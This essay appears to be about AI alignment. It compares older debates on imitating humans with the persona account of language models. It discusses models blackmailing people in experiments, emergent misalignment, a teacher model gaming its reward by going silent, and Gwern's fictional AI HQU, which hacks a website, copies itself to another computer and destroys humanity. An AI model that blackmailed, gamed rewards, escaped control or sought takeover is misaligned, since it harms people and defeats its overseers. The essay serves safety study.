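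This is a new form of Cohen's remedy, and it has a similar weakness. The benefits shrank when the conversations used in post-training didn't match the character in the comments, much as an imitator would struggle if someone put household 2's number on household 5's records. The models were also very small by current standards. A more fundamental difference from Cohen's proposal is that another language model wrote the comments, following instructions, so nobody was being imitated. Instead of finding well-adjusted people, as Cohen needed to, Minder and colleagues needed to describe a good character well enough for a model to write its comments.

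### Old failures in unfamiliar situations

The older debate was right that good behaviour in familiar situations might not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Kutasov and colleagues blamed Claude's blackmail on a gap in safety training, which is a case of the distributional shift that engineers and Dai had both warned about.

The debate did not foresee how a language model behaves in situations its training did not cover. A flight clone may crash in a situation outside its log. Krueger's imitator plans without human limits, and Dai's well-meaning human does something dreadful because human values give no sensible answer. According to the persona account, a language model instead falls back on another character that suits the scene. This failure should be easier to predict than Krueger's, because developers can look at how characters behave in similar scenes in the training text.

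*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on narrow harmful data damages the network's ability to keep characters distinct and coherent, in addition to making a nastier Assistant more likely. The network's responses then become erratic whichever character it is supposed to be playing. If this is right, part of emergent misalignment resembles the old worry about inaccurate copies more than the worry about accurate copies of bad people. Choosing a better character would be only a partial remedy, because the damaged network couldn't play that character reliably either.

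### Villains, crowds and bird names

The main proposals for copying people all started with real people, such as MIRI's trusted human or Cohen's happy households. Nobody suggested copying fictional characters such as Iago or HAL 9000. Kumar and Garrabrant came fairly close to foreseeing the risk from fiction in 2019, when they suggested keeping human text out of training. But they were worried that machines could manipulate people, not that a machine trained on stories about a murderous computer might behave like it.

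This affects what "inherited" means. While a copy of Alice can inherit only the traits she has, a model trained on her novels can also learn to behave like a murderer in one of them, even though Alice has never hurt anyone.

The debate did consider one system that could imitate many people, since Cohen's learner could switch between households. But he assumed that the operators would do the switching. In a language model, the conversation can cause the switch. Anthropic describes research which found that emotional conversations, for instance, can push a model's internal activity away from the region associated with the Assistant, making its behaviour less like an assistant's. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, a blog post about janus's essay, describes how theorists spent the 2010s arguing over which of several AI designs was safest. Janus argued that GPT was none of them. It is reasonable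 to ask whether a copy of one person would seize power, but for a language model the answer may depend on which character it is playing.

The clearest omission from the earlier arguments was that training on one narrow task could change a model's whole character, even though Cohen's own mathematics implied it. Each of his candidate programs was a guess about everything a household might do, so evidence about one kind of behaviour changed the predictions about all the others. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to two theories of a clerk. In one, she is honest, takes office pens home 10% of the time and never robs the till. In the other, she is dishonest, takes pens 90% of the time and robs the till 20% of the time. The learner starts with a 10% estimate of the chance that she will rob the till, and raises it to 18% after seeing her take one pen, although it has seen no direct evidence about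 the till.

Nobody in 2019 seems to have pointed out that a developer could cause this by accident, with a few thousand examples of bad code. The effect also occurs when nothing in the training data is immoral. In an experiment that Anthropic cites, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. The archaic names are evidence that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century.

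### The machine that read about Clippy

The essayist Gwern Branwen came much closer to the persona account in March 2022, six months before janus's essay, in a short story called *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. The story's AI, HQU, is trained partly to predict text and partly through rewards for playing games, writing programs and completing tasks on live websites. While the researcher in charge is asleep, HQU acquires the concept of being an agent in a world.

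HQU then reads an old web page about an AI named Clippy, which behaves well until it is powerful and then turns on people to make paperclips. HQU notices that Clippy's history looks just like its own, and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. Later it imagines Clippy's story ending with Clippy in control of the computers that set its reward, and estimates that this would bring far more reward than HQU has ever received. It knows that its designers would call this cheating and doesn't care.

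Even a small chance of being Clippy can affect what HQU does. If Clippy's ending were worth 10 million times the usual reward, a 0.001% chance of it would be worth 100 times the usual reward. So HQU begins to favour things Clippy would do, such as learning to hack. It also treats its own behaviour as evidence of whether it is Clippy. If Clippy is ten times as likely as any other AI to take an action, two such actions raise the probability that HQU is Clippy from 0.001% to 0.1%, and three more raise it to about 50%. HQU eventually breaks into a badly written website, copies itself to another computer and goes on to destroy humanity.

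Cohen and Hutter call the reasoning behind this the "Character Destiny Argument" and give two replies. One is that an imitator has no reason to infer that it is inside a story about a superintelligence, because its data came from humans on Earth and that explains the data better. They acknowledge that someone could deliberately cause this mistake by starting such a story and asking the imitator to continue it.

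They also reply that the story wouldn't work as a plan. A novelist can write that the machine took over the world's power stations, but she doesn't know how to take over a power station. An accurate imitator will continue her story as she would have. They argue that even if you wrote such a story on a computer that carried out your character's actions, your character wouldn't take over the world.

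The second reply is very good for a pure imitator, even a perfect one, because a perfect imitator would be no better at taking over the world than a novelist is. But both replies are much weaker for a modern assistant.

An assistant that represents itself as an AI is correct, unlike an imitator of humans that thinks it is an AI. Text about AIs is therefore relevant to predicting what the assistant will do, without anyone having to trick it into a story first. Anthropic reports that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make as many paperclips as possible.

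The claim that a story contains no workable plan also depends on the model having no other source of skill. A novelist may write "she broke into the bank's computers" without knowing how anyone does that. A model that has also learned to program by trial and reward may be able to fill in the missing steps. It could then take its aim from the story and its ability from the other training, which is roughly what happens to HQU. Cohen and Hutter refuted a simpler story than Branwen's, because their version of the argument leaves out HQU's rewards and describes a machine that only imitates human text. This is consistent with their conclusion, which covers only imitation learners, and they regard agents trained to pursue long-term rewards as a real danger.

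Many harmful plans are also simple enough for a novelist to think up. Blackmail requires only a secret and an email threatening to reveal it, and thrillers often describe how it is done. The blackmail experiments show that a model can cause harm by following a familiar plot, without a superhuman strategy. They don't contradict Cohen and Hutter, who were arguing only about extinction.

Branwen's story only partly fits the persona account, though. HQU gets the idea from Clippy but acts on it for the reward. The remedy that Tice and colleagues tested, adding stories about well-behaved AIs, might therefore not have stopped HQU, because none of those stories would have ended with an enormous reward.

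### Rewards on top of imitation

For much of the old debate, writers treated copying humans as an alternative to giving a machine a goal. Today's developers first train a model to imitate humans, then train it with rewards. Taylor's quantilizer had already combined imitation with a goal, but the older writers mostly didn't foresee that reward training would change the imitator itself and give it a new character.

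Cohen and colleagues showed that a penalty for straying from the original predictor may not keep the model close to human behaviour. Suppose an imitator has learned from the records of a clerk who files every form honestly. She might always be honest, or she might be honest only until the first power cut and then do whatever earns the most reward. If the records contain no power cut, both theories fit them perfectly.

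The second theory needs some extra instructions, and an imitator that prefers simple theories gives it less weight for that reason. If the instructions take Δ bits to write down, then

weight of second theory ≥ 2^(−Δ) × weight of first theory

With 20 extra bits, the second theory has about a millionth of the weight of the first, but the total penalty for acting on it is only about 20 bits. After the power cut, an agent can incur this penalty once and pursue reward from then on. Spread over 10,000 actions, the penalty is 0.002 bits per action, which would be very hard to notice. The clerk might never have done any of this, so an agent that is close to an imitator isn't necessarily close to the human, even if the imitator is.

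Their experiment was much more modest. The language model Mixtral played a teacher, and another copy of Mixtral played the student. A program scored how positive each of the student's replies was, and the teacher was rewarded for high scores. The teacher also had a fixed budget for departing from what the original Mixtral would have written. With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks, and a long series of quick, empty replies earned more reward than a real conversation.

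Nearly all of the departure from the original Mixtral came at the start. Once the teacher had been silent a few times, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little to the departure. The smaller budget allowed roughly as much departure as it takes to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher over the larger-budget one about 89% of the time, and over the smaller-budget one about 85% of the time.

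Staying silent is very different from seizing power, and the experiment didn't test the theory's assumption that the most rewarding strategies are usually simple. But the result does raise a problem for the persona account. Describing the silent teacher as a sulking or condescending character adds very little to the explanation that silence earned a high reward. Reward training can produce any simple pattern of behavior that the predictor hasn't ruled out, not just characters that people have written. Cohen and colleagues' remedy was a cautious imitator that asks for help, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

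### Must a good model be better than a human?

Other writers have continued the old argument about whether people are good enough to copy. *3. Uploading*, a LessWrong essay which argues that human uploads aren't aligned, distinguishes having human desires from caring about other people's desires. The distinction applies equally well to language models. Someone who wants food, status and a palace has human desires, but other people may still need protection from them. The essay defines a truly aligned agent as one that wants nothing for itself except as a way of helping others. Even devoted parents don't meet that standard, so the essay compares such an agent to an angel.

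Its author says an upload could be made without a brain scan, by training a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, first on humans in general and then on one individual. The result would closely resemble a pretrained model with a chosen persona. *Goodbye, Shoggoth* (2024), by the same author, compares a pretrained language model to a stage that produces animated puppets to suit whatever play it is given. The model has no goals of its own in this comparison. But if the puppets behave like people, the argument about uploads should apply to them too, and even a kind, clever puppet would not be morally perfect.

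Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion for more practical reasons. It wants its assistants to be comfortable with being switched off, having no lasting memory and working alongside many copies of themselves. Ordinary decent characters in books rarely have these traits, and no real person has them. Developers may therefore need to write new characters, which goes beyond the old advice to choose a trustworthy person to imitate.

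Some critics think the character is the wrong thing to look at. In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a pessimist called Doomimir compares a language model to an alien actress who can play a drunk without being drunk. In the same way, an AI can predict what nice people say without being nice. Kokotajlo had suggested almost the same thing in 2019, describing an imitator that works out what people would do while having values of its own. So part of the older debate anticipated the main rival to the persona account better than the account itself.

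Doomimir's opponent, Simplicia, replies that what the actress has been drinking doesn't affect our safety as long as she never drops the role. She points to small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. They are trained on only some of the sums, yet learn a general method and get the rest right. She thinks a network might learn to be good in the same way. Doomimir answers that goodness has no neat solution like that. He also compares a well-behaved AI to a con man who pays back five dollars so that you will lend him more.

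Simplicia then asks why niceness would get in the way of predicting nice people. Doomimir replies that training rewards whatever makes people press the approval button. A model of a nice person is useful for that, but it needn't control the AI, any more than your idea of what your boss wants controls you. Simplicia objects that this assumes there is already an agent inside, using the model for its own purposes, when as far as she can tell a language model contains only the model.

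This seems to be the crux. The actress is frightening only if she exists, and the analogy is no evidence that she does. Simplicia's arithmetic doesn't settle much either, because anyone can check a sum, while people who grade an AI's behaviour make mistakes that it could learn to exploit. In the dialogue, the postman interrupts Doomimir just as he is about to present his evidence.

Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks what would follow if Doomimir were right that the motives are alien. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AIs with strange drives would take over and create a world worthless to us. Carlsmith doubts that the drives will be that strange. Evolution couldn't make humans care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history they had no concept of genes. But a language model learns what honesty is very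 early in its training, so developers at least have a concept that training can target.

But his main argument doesn't depend on human-like motives. He distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which people trust to run the future without correction, from one that follows instructions safely. A sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right, while the other kind mainly needs to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Carlsmith compares this to a person who won't lie now even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies later. That person is following a rule against lying rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the world.

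An AI could have peculiar reasons for refusing and still be safe. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, but people rely on them because they are right often enough in the situations that come up. But a powerful AI with a long-term goal might search for a way around each prohibition. If it won't lie, it may find a way to take power without lying. Carlsmith takes this risk seriously and worries most when the AI has many easy routes to power, so he wants developers to limit those routes as well as train the AI's motives. He still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than us and have alien drives.

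If Carlsmith is right, many people in the old debate were looking for the wrong kind of goodness in the people an AI would copy. A selfish clerk who would never try to overthrow a government might be safer to copy than a saint who would do it for everyone's benefit. Yudkowsky seems to have recognized this in 2018, when he trusted Christiano and Shulman to give back control of the universe rather than to have the best plans for it.
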